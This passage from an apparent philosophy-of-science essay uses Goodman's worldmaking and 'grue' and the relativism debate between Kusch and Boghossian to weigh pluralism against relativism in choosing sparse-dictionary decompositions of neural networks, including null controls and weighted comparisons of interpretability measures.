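The first laboratory might repair its test by raising the threshold to 0.70. The random dictionary would then fail, and the fully trained dictionary from the same experiments, which scored 0.72, would pass. Because the laboratory would have chosen this threshold after seeing the scores, it should check it on another layer. Even if the threshold works there too, the laboratories may still prefer different dictionaries, one better at detecting concepts and the other at reconstruction, and null controls will not resolve that difference.

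Relativists describe this remaining disagreement well. In Kusch's account, each side can see that the other's choice follows from a reasonable weighting of values, but has no reason to adopt that choice. Boghossian objects that relativists must then regard their opponents as both faultless and mistaken. Kusch replies that people alternate between two perspectives. As agents they use their own standards, and as analysts they notice that they might have been trained in others. A pluralist may not need to alternate in this way, because if neither laboratory says that its atoms are the only parts, neither has to call the other mistaken. Each laboratory still needs evidence that the model uses its atoms.

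### Goodman's restraints

Nelson Goodman went further than Chang or Longino. In *Ways of Worldmaking* (1978), he argued that people make many right "versions" of the world and that it is pointless to look for a single world underneath them. The Sun moves in one version and stands still in another, and each is right in its own frame of reference. He called this "radical relativism under rigorous restraints". Under these restraints, a version can be wrong because it contradicts itself, clashes with observations and other things that people have good reason to accept, or sorts things into categories that are no use for prediction.

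The neuron pair and the diagonal pair look like two versions of one layer. Suppose that the later layers' response to French depends only on the first neuron. Adding (0, 1) to an activation then leaves that response unchanged. In diagonal coordinates, the same change adds 0.71 to one coefficient and subtracts 0.71 from the other, and the response is still unchanged. Somebody who started with the diagonals could therefore discover the same fact, though it would take longer to state. How the later layers respond does not depend on which coordinates people choose, even if that choice is as free as the choice of a frame of reference. Goodman could answer that describing the network in terms of layers and responses is yet another version. That may be true, but both sides in a dispute about decompositions already share that version.

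His restraint on categories bears on what counts as a feature. An atom labelled "French or chess notation" may support as little learning as the kind "gold-or-tiger". If removing the atom changes the grammar of French text, a researcher can check whether removing it has a corresponding effect on records of chess games. If so, the network may process the two alike for some purpose, even if the combination looks odd to us. Otherwise, evidence about the atom's role in French does not carry over to chess.

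Goodman had already found a harder case in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He defined "grue" to apply to things examined before a certain time if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined before that time is both green and grue, so the evidence fits both words equally well, yet people expect the next emerald to be green. They can't reject "grue" merely because its definition has two parts, because someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", which swaps the two colours, would need a two-part definition of "green".

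One could label an atom in the same way, as responding to French in every prompt tested so far and to German in all the rest. Testing more prompts will refute that label, but a similar label with a later cut-off would survive. Goodman's solution was to prefer words that people have long used in successful predictions, so a relativist can fairly say that the choice depends on human practice. But the same is true in every science that generalises from samples, so this dependence gives no special support to relativism about networks. It also doesn't rescue the first laboratory's original test, which failed on a case that somebody actually ran.

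### What any reasonable weighting excludes

Some candidate decompositions score lower than others however the measures are weighted. On layer 12 of Gemma, the fully trained dictionary scored better than the frozen-decoder one on all four of Korznikov and colleagues' measures, so it has the higher total under any weights that are non-negative and not all zero.

The soft-frozen dictionary is a closer rival because it did slightly better on editing. If the other three measures are weighted equally, it scores higher overall only when editing gets more than about 89 per cent of the weight. An engineer who only wants to edit facts could sensibly use such weights, but would be choosing an editing tool and would have no reason to call the dictionary's atoms the model's parts.

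Other candidates, such as the lookup table, the maps that also fit untrained networks and the parasite feature for carrying, don't support what their defenders claim about the trained network. Giving more weight to sparsity or intervention accuracy can't change that. A relativist who wants to keep these candidates must either give up the claim or insist that nobody may criticise the test.

The boundary between pluralism and relativism remains contested for decompositions that clearly beat the null cases but have different strengths, such as higher fidelity in one and greater stability in another. A pluralist and a moderate relativist may accept exactly the same dictionaries in these cases. The relativist says that each dictionary is correct by the standards of the people who chose it, while the pluralist says that both are correct about the network. The pluralist's claim needs evidence beyond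 the scores that each laboratory already values, such as evidence that the dictionaries succeed at new purposes.

The choice of alignment maps is a harder case for the pluralist. Controls that use untrained networks and new inputs can rule out the most permissive maps. But a researcher who allows only linear maps and one who also allows some non-linear maps may agree on the results of every control run so far and still disagree about which variables the network contains.
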